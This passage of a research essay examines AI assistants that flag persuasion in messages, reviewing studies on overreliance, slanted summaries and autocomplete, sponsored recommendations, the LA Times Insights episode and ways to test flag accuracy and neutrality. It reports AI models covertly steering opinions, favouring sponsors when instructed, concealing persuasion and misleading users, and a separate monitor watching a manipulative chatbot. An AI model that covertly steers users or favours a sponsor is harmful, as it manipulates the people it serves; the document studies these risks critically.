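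The results a week later were much the same, except for a difference between the control group and the group that had seen flags and context (p = 0.033). Five groups give ten pairs to compare, so one p-value that low could easily arise by chance.

The comparison during use has a serious weakness, because it sets people reading Article 1 with the extension against people reading Article 2 without it. The articles were about equally difficult to read but covered different topics. If Article 1 gave people more to think about, scores would be higher during use and then fall on Article 2, even if the extension did nothing. Having some of the control group read Article 1 unaided would have settled this. Using the extension also means selecting text and opening notes, so people may have thought harder just because they spent more effort on the article.

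The comparison after use is more reliable because everyone read the same article without help. It shows no large improvement after one session. With about 100 people in each group, though, the study would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, and some of the inoculation videos described earlier had smaller effects than that.

Hoferer and colleagues conclude that people used the extension as a "crutch" instead of developing their own critical thinking. That word overstates the evidence. After the extension was gone, people did about as well as those who had never had it, so they hadn't learned from it, but they hadn't got worse either. They may also have failed to learn because some flags were wrong. If GPT-4o labelled Article 1 unreliably, even an attentive reader would have come away with a confused idea of the techniques.

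### Can people lose a skill they already had?

A longer study found signs of an actual decline. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people from the United States and the United Kingdom for a month. Participants judged news headlines with pictures, some real and some generated by AI. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, they judged four items alone, then discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer. Finally, they judged four new items without help.

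The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed with it. This is close to what one would expect, because the researchers had already removed the six items out of 55 that the chatbot got wrong. On new items, participants' unaided accuracy was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first. The decline came almost entirely from fakes that they accepted as real, while their accuracy on real items stayed about the same. If they had simply become more trusting, they would have done better on the real items, so they seem to have become worse at telling real items from fakes.

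The timing makes it harder to blame the decline on a loss of skill. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants talked to the chatbot, fell by only seven points over the month, which could be chance. The steep decline appeared only straight after the conversations. Participants had just discussed four items for up to nine rounds each, so they may have been tired or bored, and more so by the third session. Rani and colleagues accept that fatigue could explain part of the result. The study also had no group that judged news items for a month without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much accuracy would have fallen anyway.

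Readers still need some skill of their own at spotting persuasion techniques, because an assistant produces false alarms that only a reader with some skill can catch. Dana will also meet persuasion where no software is running, for example when a volunteer comes to her door.

### Warnings that people ignore or resent

Some people have the opposite problem and take too little notice of good warnings. If Dana gets 40 e-mails a day with two flags each, she will soon stop reading the 80 flags, even if most are correct. Psychologists call this fading response habituation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people respond less to computer security warnings the more often they see them. Varying how a warning looks can slow the decline. People also disregard warnings more when they interrupt another task, so a flag shown when Dana finishes an e-mail might get more attention than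 one that appears in the middle of a sentence.

Useful warnings can also be irritating. In the experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, people rated fact-checks, indicators and notes from other users as more helpful than a simple prompt to think about accuracy, but also as more annoying. They found warnings with mistakes less helpful and more annoying than those without. Several people who wore the smartwatch wanted to be able to turn it off, and some thought it would be rude to use it among friends.

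Irritation can be useful if it leads a reader to check the claim rather than switch the watch off. One participant in that study imagined the watch buzzing at something they firmly believed, and said it would "annoy me enough to prove the watch is wrong".

Who issues the warning also affects whether people accept it. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, showed 2,049 Facebook and Twitter users eight posts, four of them false. The false posts carried either no warning or one credited to the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. All four warnings reduced trust in the false posts. The AI warning worked slightly better than the rest because people who distrusted news organisations responded strongly to it, while they took less notice than others of the other three warnings. Among people who trusted news organisations, the source made no significant difference.

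That could make an AI assistant valuable, because it might reach people who dismiss fact-checkers. But every warning in the experiment was correct, and people who defer to AI warnings may also defer to wrong ones. The evidence is mixed, since Horne cites earlier experiments in which fact-checkers' warnings worked better or earned more trust than AI warnings. The data come from May 2023, and people have since had several years to form opinions of AI from their own use.

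Dana might trust every flag at first. But if the assistant flags the word "gift" in an appeal from her own school, she might ignore the next ten flags, including a correct one on a scam. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, trust fell gradually when people repeatedly caught the AI misleading them and recovered after a run of sound explanations. Adjusting trust this way is reasonable if people notice the mistakes, but they are least likely to notice mistakes that come with good explanations.

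### Remedies

There is only weak evidence that showing uncertainty, the most obvious remedy, keeps readers from trusting the assistant too much. When ChatGPT gave uncertain answers about two false headlines, people who saw the answers believed the headlines more than people who saw no answer. The answers often began with phrases like "It is possible that", which a hurried reader could take as mild support. Two headlines are too few to show that admitting uncertainty generally backfires, but they suggest that a bare "unsure" is risky and that a note should name the missing fact instead, for example "No date found for the council's vote". Dana could then look for the date herself.

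Standard disclaimers may do even less. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short advice texts about finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer attached. Moving the disclaimer or putting it in bold did not significantly change how much people said it influenced them. A few people saw the disclaimer on the AI texts as a sign of honesty and became more confident in the text. The measurements are doubtful, though, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.1 out of 5, almost the same as those who saw a banner at the top (3.3).

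Asking a question may be safer than giving a verdict. The assistant could print "When does the council vote?" beside sentence 3 instead of "False urgency". Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the logic of statements better when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it explained its reasoning or gave no feedback. If the assistant is wrong, a question also does less damage than an accusation, since Dana loses only the time it takes to answer. But a question can also imply an accusation, as "Why might the charity want you to hurry?" does.

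The month-long study of news items offers some support for having the chatbot ask guiding questions. In conversations about fakes, guiding questions were associated with better unaided accuracy before each session (a correlation of 0.46), while giving away the answer at the start was associated with worse unaided accuracy (−0.31). Guiding questions were also weakly associated with lower accuracy during the conversations themselves. The study didn't randomly assign the chatbot to ask questions, and it may have asked more of people who were already good at the task. If the pattern is real, a designer has to choose between helping Dana judge today's e-mail accurately and preparing her to judge later ones on her own.

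Forcing people to think has had mixed results. Making them commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice has reduced automation bias in single decisions. But in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three such methods failed to reduce the effect of biased advice. Requiring written replies also added no detectable benefit to the cartoon dog's warnings.

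There is better evidence for making flags quick to check, because explanations reduced overreliance when checking was quick. The note on the deadline should link to the council's agenda, and the note on the other hospital should link to the plan. The assistant could also leave out any note it can't support with a link, though it would then miss some real problems.

Hoferer and colleagues suggest building lasting skill through repeated lessons and help that fades out as the user improves. Repetition has some support, since reminders helped restore the effects of inoculation in experiments by Maertens and colleagues, but fading is untested. An assistant might flag every technique in Dana's first 20 e-mails, then mark only the sentence and let her name the technique, and later show its flags only after she had guessed. She would get less protection while she learned, so it would make sense to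 keep full warnings for likely scams and fade out the flags on bandwagon appeals.

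## Could the assistant become a new source of influence?

When the assistant flags "gift" as loaded language, it makes an accidental mistake that could hurt either side of an argument. An assistant with a slant could do more damage using only correct flags. Dana could check every flag against the e-mail, find nothing wrong, and still get a lopsided view of the hospital dispute.

### Steering without a false statement

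Suppose that a second group, Safer Nights, supports the council's plan and writes to Dana a day after the charity:

> (1) Night staff at Larkfield are so overstretched that somebody will die there this winter. (2) The council's plan would move them into a larger team. (3) Thousands of your neighbours support it. (4) Sign our petition by Friday.

Like the charity, Safer Nights frightens its readers, appeals to what other people think and sets a deadline of its own. It also leaves out the extra ten minutes' drive. An assistant that leaned towards the council could still treat the two e-mails very differently:

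| The assistant's choice | Charity's e-mail | Safer Nights' e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| What it flags | Fear, false urgency and bandwagon | Fear |
| How it words the fear flag | "Predicts a death near your home and offers no evidence" | "Raises a concern about staffing" |
| What context it adds | The night service is moving to a larger hospital four miles away | The larger hospital has more senior doctors at night |
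| What it passes over | The drive takes ten minutes longer | The council doesn't vote for another six weeks |

Every note in the table could be true, yet an assistant with the opposite slant could reverse each row. Dana would see only one set of notes and have nothing to compare it with. The slant could be unintentional. If the classifier had been trained mostly on examples written by protest groups, it might score their wording higher than the same techniques in official prose.

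Wording alone can change how people receive a message. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that when a language model toned down some of the most divisive headlines the researchers could find, conservative readers became more receptive and liberal readers were not put off. The paper suggests that the effect may depend partly on headlines being short, because readers have no further text to check the new wording against. A flag is just as short, though Dana can at least reread the sentence it marks.

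### Experiments with slanted assistants

The experiments closest to a slanted flagger used AI systems that summarise search results or help people write. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, others had one that stressed harms, and a control group saw no summary.

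Each summary moved readers' attitudes towards the side it presented by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This left the two groups about half a standard deviation apart, so a random reader of the benefits version would be more favourable than a random reader of the harms version about 64% of the time. The harms version also shifted people's intentions and their support for related policies by about 0.2 standard deviations. The benefits version had no detectable effect on either, but this difference between the versions could be due to chance.

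Summaries of harms changed attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, so it may matter whether an assistant puts its notes above an e-mail or below it. Summaries of benefits had the most effect on people who knew little about the issue or trusted AI more. Dana, who hasn't read the council's plan, would be in the first group.

Some of this shift may be ordinary learning, since a person who reads about a real harm has reason to reconsider. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an assistant's influence comes from the information alone. Their two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

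In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. One group got autocomplete suggestions from a model instructed to favour the tests. A second group read a list of the model's arguments before writing unaided, and a control group got nothing. On a five-point scale, people with autocomplete finished nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the control group. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect of autocomplete. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who never accepted a suggestion.

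The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who saw the model's suggestions moved towards its position, while the control group's did not change. Most people thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the team, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

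These results apply most directly to Forethought's proposed "write mode". A slanted write mode could change the opinions of the charity's volunteers as well as the e-mails they write. The effect on a reader like Dana may be weaker, because she doesn't have to put the assistant's view into her own words.

The failed warnings suggest that a line such as "This assistant may be biased" may not be enough. Orchinik and Rand's notice did reduce the influence of political chatbots. But those chatbots argued openly, so people had an argument to resist, whereas a slanted note looks like help.

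Older studies had similar findings. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found that people with an opinionated writing assistant were twice as likely to write in agreement with it. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans talked freely with a chatbot with a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant or no slant, then gave opinions on little-known topics and divided a budget.

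A slant might also stay with people after they stop using the assistant. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about 33% of the time, and working with it made their own judgements more biased. Judging faces is very different from reading political e-mails, but if flags have the same effect, a user who has seen only one side's e-mails flagged may come to read that side more suspiciously on her own.

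The cartoon dog's dismissable warnings changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe such a monitor as a second layer of persuasion, and note that a company with the wrong incentives could use the same mechanism to steer people.

### Where a slant could come from

A language model can pick up a slant from its training data without anyone intending it. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries made news less politically biased overall, but the direction of the remaining shifts depended on the topic. Among politically neutral articles about immigration, 10% got a left-leaning summary and 2% a right-leaning one. For gender and diversity, the figures were 14% and 3%. Right-leaning immigration articles also got neutral summaries more often than left-leaning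 ones (36% versus 16%).

Most neutral articles stayed neutral when summarised, so an assistant like this might well be less slanted than the messages it checks. When a summary did slant a neutral article, it was more likely to push it towards the outlet's usual leaning than away from it, so training data can't fully explain the slant. The labelled examples also matter for an assistant that flags persuasion. If one party's supporters marked most of the passages in a training set, the model would learn what sounds loaded to them.

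The maker's commercial interests are a second source of influence. An assistant whose maker sells advertising could flag the charity's midnight deadline but not an advertiser's "only two rooms left". *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes how quickly advertising has reached AI products. Google put advertisements in its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. The ChatGPT advertisements reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

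The same paper re-examines work by Wu and colleagues, who gave 23 models a mild instruction to favour a sponsor. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Salvi and colleagues found that human shoppers follow such recommendations when choosing e-books. Their chatbots sold far more sponsored books than a search page did, even when instructed to conceal that they were persuading.

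Makers could steer users towards their own products in the same way. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, collected 1,536 answers to real shopping questions. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of the answers in which it recommended products, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini and 2% for Google's AI search summaries. That isn't evidence of a commercial slant, and the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, which makes a fixed favourite unlikely. But friendly first-person recommendations would be a good way for a company to promote particular products if it wanted to.

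The last section suggested that an assistant could print a question, such as "When does the council vote?", instead of a verdict, but questions can steer people too. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines shopping agents that influence a purchase through the questions they choose to ask. It tested only simulated shoppers, so it shows only that this kind of influence is possible. In Dana's case, the assistant could put three probing questions beside the charity's e-mail and none beside the one from Safer Nights.

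All of these commercial experiments used assistants that recommend things, so we can only guess from their incentives whether the makers of flaggers would favour their customers. Forethought also worries that AI companies might eventually try to subtly shape users' opinions.

Government demands for neutrality can introduce a slant of their own. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, telling federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models shouldn't favour. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Both governments claim to be keeping AI systems sound, but each uses its own definition of a sound answer.

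Neutrality is also hard to define for flags. A regulator might require an assistant to flag both sides of a dispute equally often. If the charity used four techniques and its opponent used one, the assistant could comply only by hiding correct flags or inventing wrong ones. A rule requiring the same standard for everyone would allow all four flags on the charity, but somebody would still have to decide whether "closing" the department is loaded wording or "consolidating" it is a euphemism. The council's stake in that decision is a good reason not to let it write the rule.

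Users may cause the fourth kind of slant themselves, without any interference from a company or government. Dana might enjoy seeing flags all over Safer Nights' e-mail but be irritated by flags on her own side's messages. If she dismisses most of the flags on her side and the assistant learns from her clicks, it will gradually stop showing them.

The evidence for this is indirect. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that flattering AI systems reinforce beliefs because people tend to test an idea by looking for cases that fit it. Its example is a 1960 experiment in which Peter Wason asked people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Many guessed "increasing even numbers" and tried 8, 10, 12, which fitted. The real rule was any increasing numbers, so trying 1, 2, 3 would have taught them more.

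A user who pastes in only her opponents' messages makes the same mistake. Each time, the assistant finds real techniques, because most campaigns use some, and she concludes that her opponents are the manipulative ones. She would find just as many in her own side's messages if she checked them.

### The Los Angeles Times notes

On 3 March 2025, the Los Angeles Times began adding AI-generated notes to opinion pieces through a feature called Insights. The notes placed each piece on a left-right political scale, summarised it, and listed "different views on the topic". The AI companies Particle and Perplexity helped supply the feature, and no editor reviewed the notes before publication, according to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*.

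One of the pieces was Gustavo Arellano's column about how Anaheim, California, had removed Ku Klux Klan members from its city council a century earlier. Insights added a note that local accounts occasionally present the 1920s Klan as white Protestants responding to social change rather than as an explicitly hate-driven movement, "minimizing its ideological threat". A second note cited critics who thought that dwelling on the Klan distracted from Anaheim's diversity today. A New York Times reporter drew attention to the notes, and the Los Angeles Times removed them from the column the day after Insights launched. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that some readers cancelled their subscriptions.

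The many reports that an AI system had defended the Klan weren't quite accurate. Arellano pointed out that news reports had quoted the first note without its last four words, which make clear that the local accounts play down the Klan's threat. According to Futurism, he also accepted that the notes weren't exactly wrong. In TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*, Hector Becerra, the LA Times's managing editor, insists that the note "did not defend the KKK" but concedes that its phrasing was so backwards that people misread it.

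The episode is a real example of steering by context. Insights had to supply a different view for each piece, even when the subject was the Klan, and the heading made a fringe excuse look like one side of a reasonable debate. An assistant with the same rule would have to supply a counterpoint even to a plain fact about the council's vote. Nobody appears to have measured whether the notes changed readers' opinions, so the known damage was to the newspaper's reputation.

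The political labels had problems too. Matt Lewis, a columnist who calls himself a Reagan Republican, had a column labelled "center-left". He attributed this to its criticism of Trump, though he thought the counterpoints were fair. Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025), an Associated Press story, also reports accusations that the newspaper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, was trying to please Trump. Soon-Shiong denied this and said he wanted to avoid an echo chamber.

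CTV News' *LA Times adds AI-generated counterpoints to opinion pieces* notes that the feature launched while the administration was pressuring news organisations over unfavourable reporting. None of this shows that the owner or the government influenced the note about the Klan. Poor design and a lack of human review are enough to explain it. But readers couldn't be sure of that, and their doubts about the owner made an awkward sentence look like a political choice. The newspaper kept Insights on its other opinion pieces.

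### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to keep the monitor separate from the system it watches, since a company that checks its own chatbot has reasons to judge it leniently. In the cartoon dog experiment, a model from OpenAI wrote the chatbot's messages and an open model from Meta checked them. But the maker of a separate monitor has its own interests too. The monitor may also have been trained on much of the same text as the chatbot, so both could miss the same things. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider independent audits of the monitor a minimum requirement.

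They also want the monitor to run on the user's own device, both to keep messages private and because a company that monitored many conversations could learn which users are easiest to steer. In their experiment, people who trusted AI more tended to follow the manipulative chatbot more often (a correlation of 0.22) and to report less manipulation (−0.33). Their prototype ran on their own server, so private monitoring was still a plan.

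Publishing the model, as Meta does for Scam Alert, lets outsiders test its behaviour for political slant, which nobody can find by reading the model's billions of numbers. But an open model will also follow slanted instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* tested ten open models, and they recommended sponsored products when the operator's instructions nudged them to. For outsiders to check an assistant for slant, its maker would therefore also have to publish the assistant's instructions and the sources it searches for background.

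In that paper, asking for a table in about thirty tokens cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across the ten open models, and to zero across two from OpenAI. Dana might similarly ask for a single table of every technique in both hospital e-mails. Nobody seems to have tested whether that works for flags, and she would have to suspect a slant first.

Published criteria let outsiders hold the assistant to a standard. Forethought thinks that a tool for rating public figures would need a method, and perhaps individual ratings, that others can audit. Individual decisions matter more for flags, because an assistant can define "appeal to fear" well and still apply the definition to only one side. Authors may also write messages to escape or mislead the flagger, which detailed criteria would make easier.

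Users could also choose which flags they see. Forethought's option to hide categories would let Dana switch off bandwagon flags and keep the ones about deadlines. This is safer than letting her hide flags on particular senders, because a hidden category disappears from her own side's messages as well as her opponents'. Hiding categories can still favour one side, though. If protest groups rely on fear and official bodies rely on vague wording, a user who hides only the fear flags will see fewer warnings on the protesters' messages but just as many on the official ones.

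### One checker or many?

A single trusted checker would be easier to audit than many. Researchers could concentrate on one model, one set of instructions and one list of sources, and a flaw they found would need fixing only once. Even auditing one checker would be a lot of work. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared the chatbots people use with the versions the same companies offer to programmers. Only 12% of ChatGPT's source websites matched between the two versions, and about 15% of Gemini's. An auditor who tested only the programmers' version could miss what users see. With twenty assistants, each with its own updates and settings, most would probably get no serious audit.

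A shared checker also makes errors public. The New York Times reporter could spot the notes on Arellano's column because every reader got the same ones. If each subscriber had used a private assistant, a few might have seen something odd, and nobody else would have known.

The argument for having many checkers is that a single one would be too tempting to capture. An owner, a large advertiser or a government with its own idea of neutrality could use it to slant how a whole country interprets what it reads, and users would have no other flags to compare. With several providers, a captured one affects only its own users, who can leave. Competitors also have a reason to look for faults in each other's work. AllSides, which rates the political bias of news outlets and had worked with the Los Angeles Times until February 2025, publicly criticised the newspaper for putting bias labels on opinion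 pieces but not on news. AllSides had its own interest in the matter, but it also had experience in rating bias.

This argument assumes that readers will choose the most accurate assistant, but they may not. Forethought expects unreliable sources to attack any tool that rates them badly, and perhaps to build rival tools. Dana might pick an assistant that flags the council and Safer Nights, while her neighbour Omar picks one that flags the charity. Both would feel well protected. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, search summaries left two groups half a standard deviation apart after one page, and Dana and Omar would read one-sided notes every day.

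If assistants from different providers slant in different directions, the effects could cancel out on average across the population while pushing individual people further apart. A single slanted assistant that everyone used would push them all the same way, which makes it more dangerous in an election or a local vote but perhaps less divisive between neighbours.

The two sides disagree partly because they assume that whoever provides the flags must also vouch for them. Several companies could offer assistants while independent groups run the same public tests on all of them. These could include flip tests, which present two messages that differ only in whose side they take. Capturing one assistant would then be less useful, because comparing its scores with its competitors' would reveal its slant. Other researchers could rerun the tests if they suspected the testers. Forethought proposes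 something similar for AI systems in general, with published rankings aimed at journalists and other influential readers. It expects most people never to look at them.

That compromise helps only if a bad score makes some users leave an assistant. Researchers could test this by offering people two assistants, one that flags both sides and one that flags only their opponents, with the test scores shown beside each. They could then record which one people still use a month later.

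## How could the accuracy and neutrality of the flags be tested?

Test scores would help Dana choose between two assistants only if the tests measured the right things. Testers would need to compare each assistant's flags with the judgements of careful readers, check whether it treats both sides of a dispute alike, and measure how its flags affect people's beliefs. An assistant could do well on any one of these tests and badly on the others.

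### Accuracy when manipulation is rare

Suppose testers collect 10,000 sentences from ordinary e-mails, and 5% of them are manipulative. If the assistant flags 80% of the manipulative sentences, its recall is 80%. If it also mistakenly flags 10% of the rest, its false-alarm rate is 10%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Sound | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |

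Only 400 of the 1,350 flags are right, a precision of about 30%. Sound sentences outnumber manipulative ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate on sound sentences produces more flags than a high success rate on manipulative ones. The assistant classifies 89.5% of all sentences correctly, but that figure doesn't show the low precision, and an assistant that never flagged anything would score 95%.

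If $b$ is the share of sentences that are manipulative, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}$$

The same assistant would have a precision of 89% on a test set where half the sentences were manipulative, so published figures can look much better than what a user would see. For example, about 66% of the cartoon dog's warnings were right when more than a third of the messages in each chat were manipulative. The dog also flagged roughly a quarter of the neutral messages. With the same error rates and manipulation in only 5% of messages, about 16% of its warnings would be right.

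A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more cases. The last column below gives the chance that a sound ten-sentence e-mail gets at least one flag, if the errors are independent. The recall and false-alarm rates are invented.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Sound e-mails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 10% | 400 | 950 | 30% | 65% |
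| Medium | 60% | 2% | 300 | 190 | 61% | 18% |
| Strict | 40% | 0.4% | 200 | 38 | 84% | 4% |

The smartwatch experiment suggested, very roughly, that warnings do more good than harm only when more than 63% of them are right. To reach that figure without missing more cases, the assistant would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 2.5%. It could also use a strict threshold for pop-ups and a lenient one for faint underlines, which are easy to ignore.

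Recall is harder to measure than precision. Marking 10,000 sentences by hand takes a lot of work, so testers might check all 1,350 flagged sentences but only a random 500 of the 8,650 unflagged ones. They would find about six manipulative sentences in that sample. With so few, the total among all the unflagged sentences could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 225, which would put recall between 64% and 91%. Testers who want a firm figure for recall have to read thousands of unflagged sentences.

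### Scoring flags that careful readers dispute

So far every sentence has been either manipulative or sound, but careful readers often disagree. Suppose that five of them judge four sentences from the Larkfield e-mail:

| Sentence | Readers who see the technique | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (appeal to fear) | 5 of 5 | Flags it |
| 4 (bandwagon) | 3 of 5 | Flags it |
| 5 (targeting) | 2 of 5 | Leaves it |
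| 7 (loaded language) | 0 of 5 | Flags it |

The usual method, a majority vote, counts the flags on sentences 2 and 4 as right and the flag on sentence 7 as wrong, so precision is 0.67 and recall is 1. But it treats the disputed bandwagon flag and the fear flag as equally certain, and it doesn't penalize the assistant for leaving sentence 5 unflagged, even though two readers objected to that sentence.

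Testers could instead give each flag credit equal to the share of readers who agree with it. The three flags then get 1, 0.6 and 0, which total 1.6, so precision is 1.6 divided by 3, or 0.53. The readers' shares for all four sentences add up to 2, so recall is 0.80, and F1 is 0.64. No set of flags on these sentences could have an F1 above 0.80, because the readers themselves don't agree. Testers should publish that maximum beside the score, or people will think 0.64 is further from the best possible result than it is.

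*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic measure of political leaning this way. Raters placed passages on a five-point scale without seeing the measure's scores. The measure's correlation with each rater was between 0.31 and 0.37, roughly half the correlation between human raters, which was 0.64. When the team averaged the passages on each topic, the measure's correlation with each rater rose to between 0.51 and 0.77, because errors on individual passages partly cancel out. Similarly, an assistant whose flags are often wrong could still give a fair picture of how two campaigns compare over hundreds of messages, but that wouldn't help Dana judge the single message she is reading.

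An assistant could also estimate how many readers would agree with a flag, for example "About 60% of readers would call this a bandwagon appeal." Testers would then score the estimate by its squared distance from the real share. For sentence 4, where the real share is 60%, an estimate of 95% would have an error of 0.12. This scoring would favor assistants that can identify which of their flags are debatable.

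These scores don't measure whether council staff and hospital campaigners disagree systematically, so testers should recruit readers from both groups and report each group's verdicts separately.

### Flip tests

A flip test compares how the assistant treats two mirrored messages, so testers don't need to agree on whether either message should be flagged. One message might read, "If the night department closes, somebody will die this winter," and the other, "If the night department stays open, somebody will die this winter." A fair assistant flags both as appeals to fear or flags neither.

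Suppose that testers write 200 such pairs, with side A opposing the council's plan and side B supporting it:

| | B's version flagged | B's version not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **A's version flagged** | 100 | 40 |
| **A's version not flagged** | 10 | 50 |

The assistant flags 140 of A's messages and 110 of B's. To judge whether that gap could be luck, testers can ignore the 150 pairs that the assistant treated alike, since those favour neither side. In the other 50, an assistant with no slant would be equally likely to flag either version, as if it had tossed a coin. It flagged only A's version 40 times and only B's 10 times. Fifty fair coin tosses produce a split at least that lopsided about once in 42,000 tries. Statisticians call this McNemar's test, and a quick version of it uses the formula:

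$$\frac{(40-10)^2}{40+10} = 18$$

Any result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

So the slant is real. The difference in flag rates is 15 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 22. If the 50 pairs on which the assistant contradicted itself had split 28 to 22 instead, there would be no good evidence of slant, because a gap that large occurs by chance nearly half the time. The assistant would still have contradicted itself on a quarter of all pairs, which is a different fault, so a report should give both the difference in flag rates and the rate of contradiction. The number of pairs matters too, because with only 20 pairs in total and the same proportions, the split would be four to one, which would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

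Testers can also swap which organisation, ideology or client is associated with a position, as Forethought suggests, to find out whether an AI system favours the company that made it. Another of Forethought's tests changes the user's views. For the hospital e-mails, testers could tell the assistant that its user supports the charity, then that she supports the council, and count how many flags change.

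The wording of each pair has a large effect. Amayuelas and colleagues asked 11 models to write for, against and neutrally about 14 political topics in 16 languages, and measured where each neutral passage fell between the model's own two one-sided versions. About 88% of the variation in those positions was between answers to differently worded requests, with the model, topic and language held the same. Setting the models to give their most predictable answers didn't change that share. Testers should therefore write each pair in several ways, or they may mistake an effect of phrasing for a slant.

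The language of the request explained about five times as much of the remaining variation as the choice of model did. An assistant that passes in English may therefore fail in Polish. But the team translated its prompts only once, so some of the apparent effect may come from the particular translations.

Writing a true mirror image of a message is also hard. Closing a hospital department and keeping it open carry different risks, and an assistant that knows the ambulance times might rightly add a note to only one of the two messages. Flip tests are therefore most reliable for flags that depend on wording alone. Invented disputes avoid the problem of background facts but can't reveal a bias towards a real party, so testers need pairs about both real and invented disputes.

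An assistant that flags nothing or flags everything would pass every flip test, so accuracy tests are needed too.

### Why equal flag rates are the wrong target

Counting the flags on each side's real messages and expecting the totals to match would be a simpler test of neutrality, but it has the same problem as the regulator's rule in the last section. Suppose sides A and B each send 1,000 messages, and 400 of A's appeal to fear but only 100 of B's do. To flag 250 on each side, the assistant would have to leave out 150 correct flags on A's messages and add 150 false ones to B's, so 60% of its flags on B's messages would be wrong.

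A better target is for the assistant to make the same kinds of mistake at the same rate on both sides. Say it catches 80% of real fear appeals and wrongly flags 5% of the other messages, whoever sent them:

| | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | 320 | 30 | 91% |
| Side B | 80 | 45 | 64% |

Dana should still trust a flag on A's messages more than one on B's, because B uses fear less often. The maker could raise the threshold for B until precision matched, but the assistant would then miss a larger share of B's fear appeals than of A's. An assistant that makes mistakes can't equalise all of these measures while the two sides use fear at different rates. B's supporters could reasonably ask for equal precision, and A's for equal recall, so testers should publish both.

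This comparison depends on readers deciding that 400 of A's messages really use fear. If those readers sympathised with B, their labels would be slanted, and an assistant with the same slant could look accurate. Flip tests don't have this weakness. If the assistant flags A's real messages four times as often but treats flipped pairs alike, the difference probably comes from how A writes.

### How AI developers measure even-handedness

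Since 2025, AI companies have published results from related tests, which cover chatbots' own answers about politics rather than flags on other people's messages. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated method called Paired Prompts, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for help arguing for a Democratic healthcare policy and the other for a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It also recorded refusals and whether each answer acknowledged the other side.

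A chatbot that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other would score badly for even-handedness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% and 96% for two newer Claude models.

Anthropic's own model was the judge, so the company repeated some of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs. Human graders agreed with each other on only 85% in a similar exercise. But models that agree can still make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. A grader of flags could similarly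 pass a polite note that never names the technique.

The comparison between companies is also imperfect. Anthropic tested Claude with its standing instructions, which ask for political balance, but had no public instructions to use for GPT-5 or Gemini. That could favour Claude, although Gemini still scored highest.

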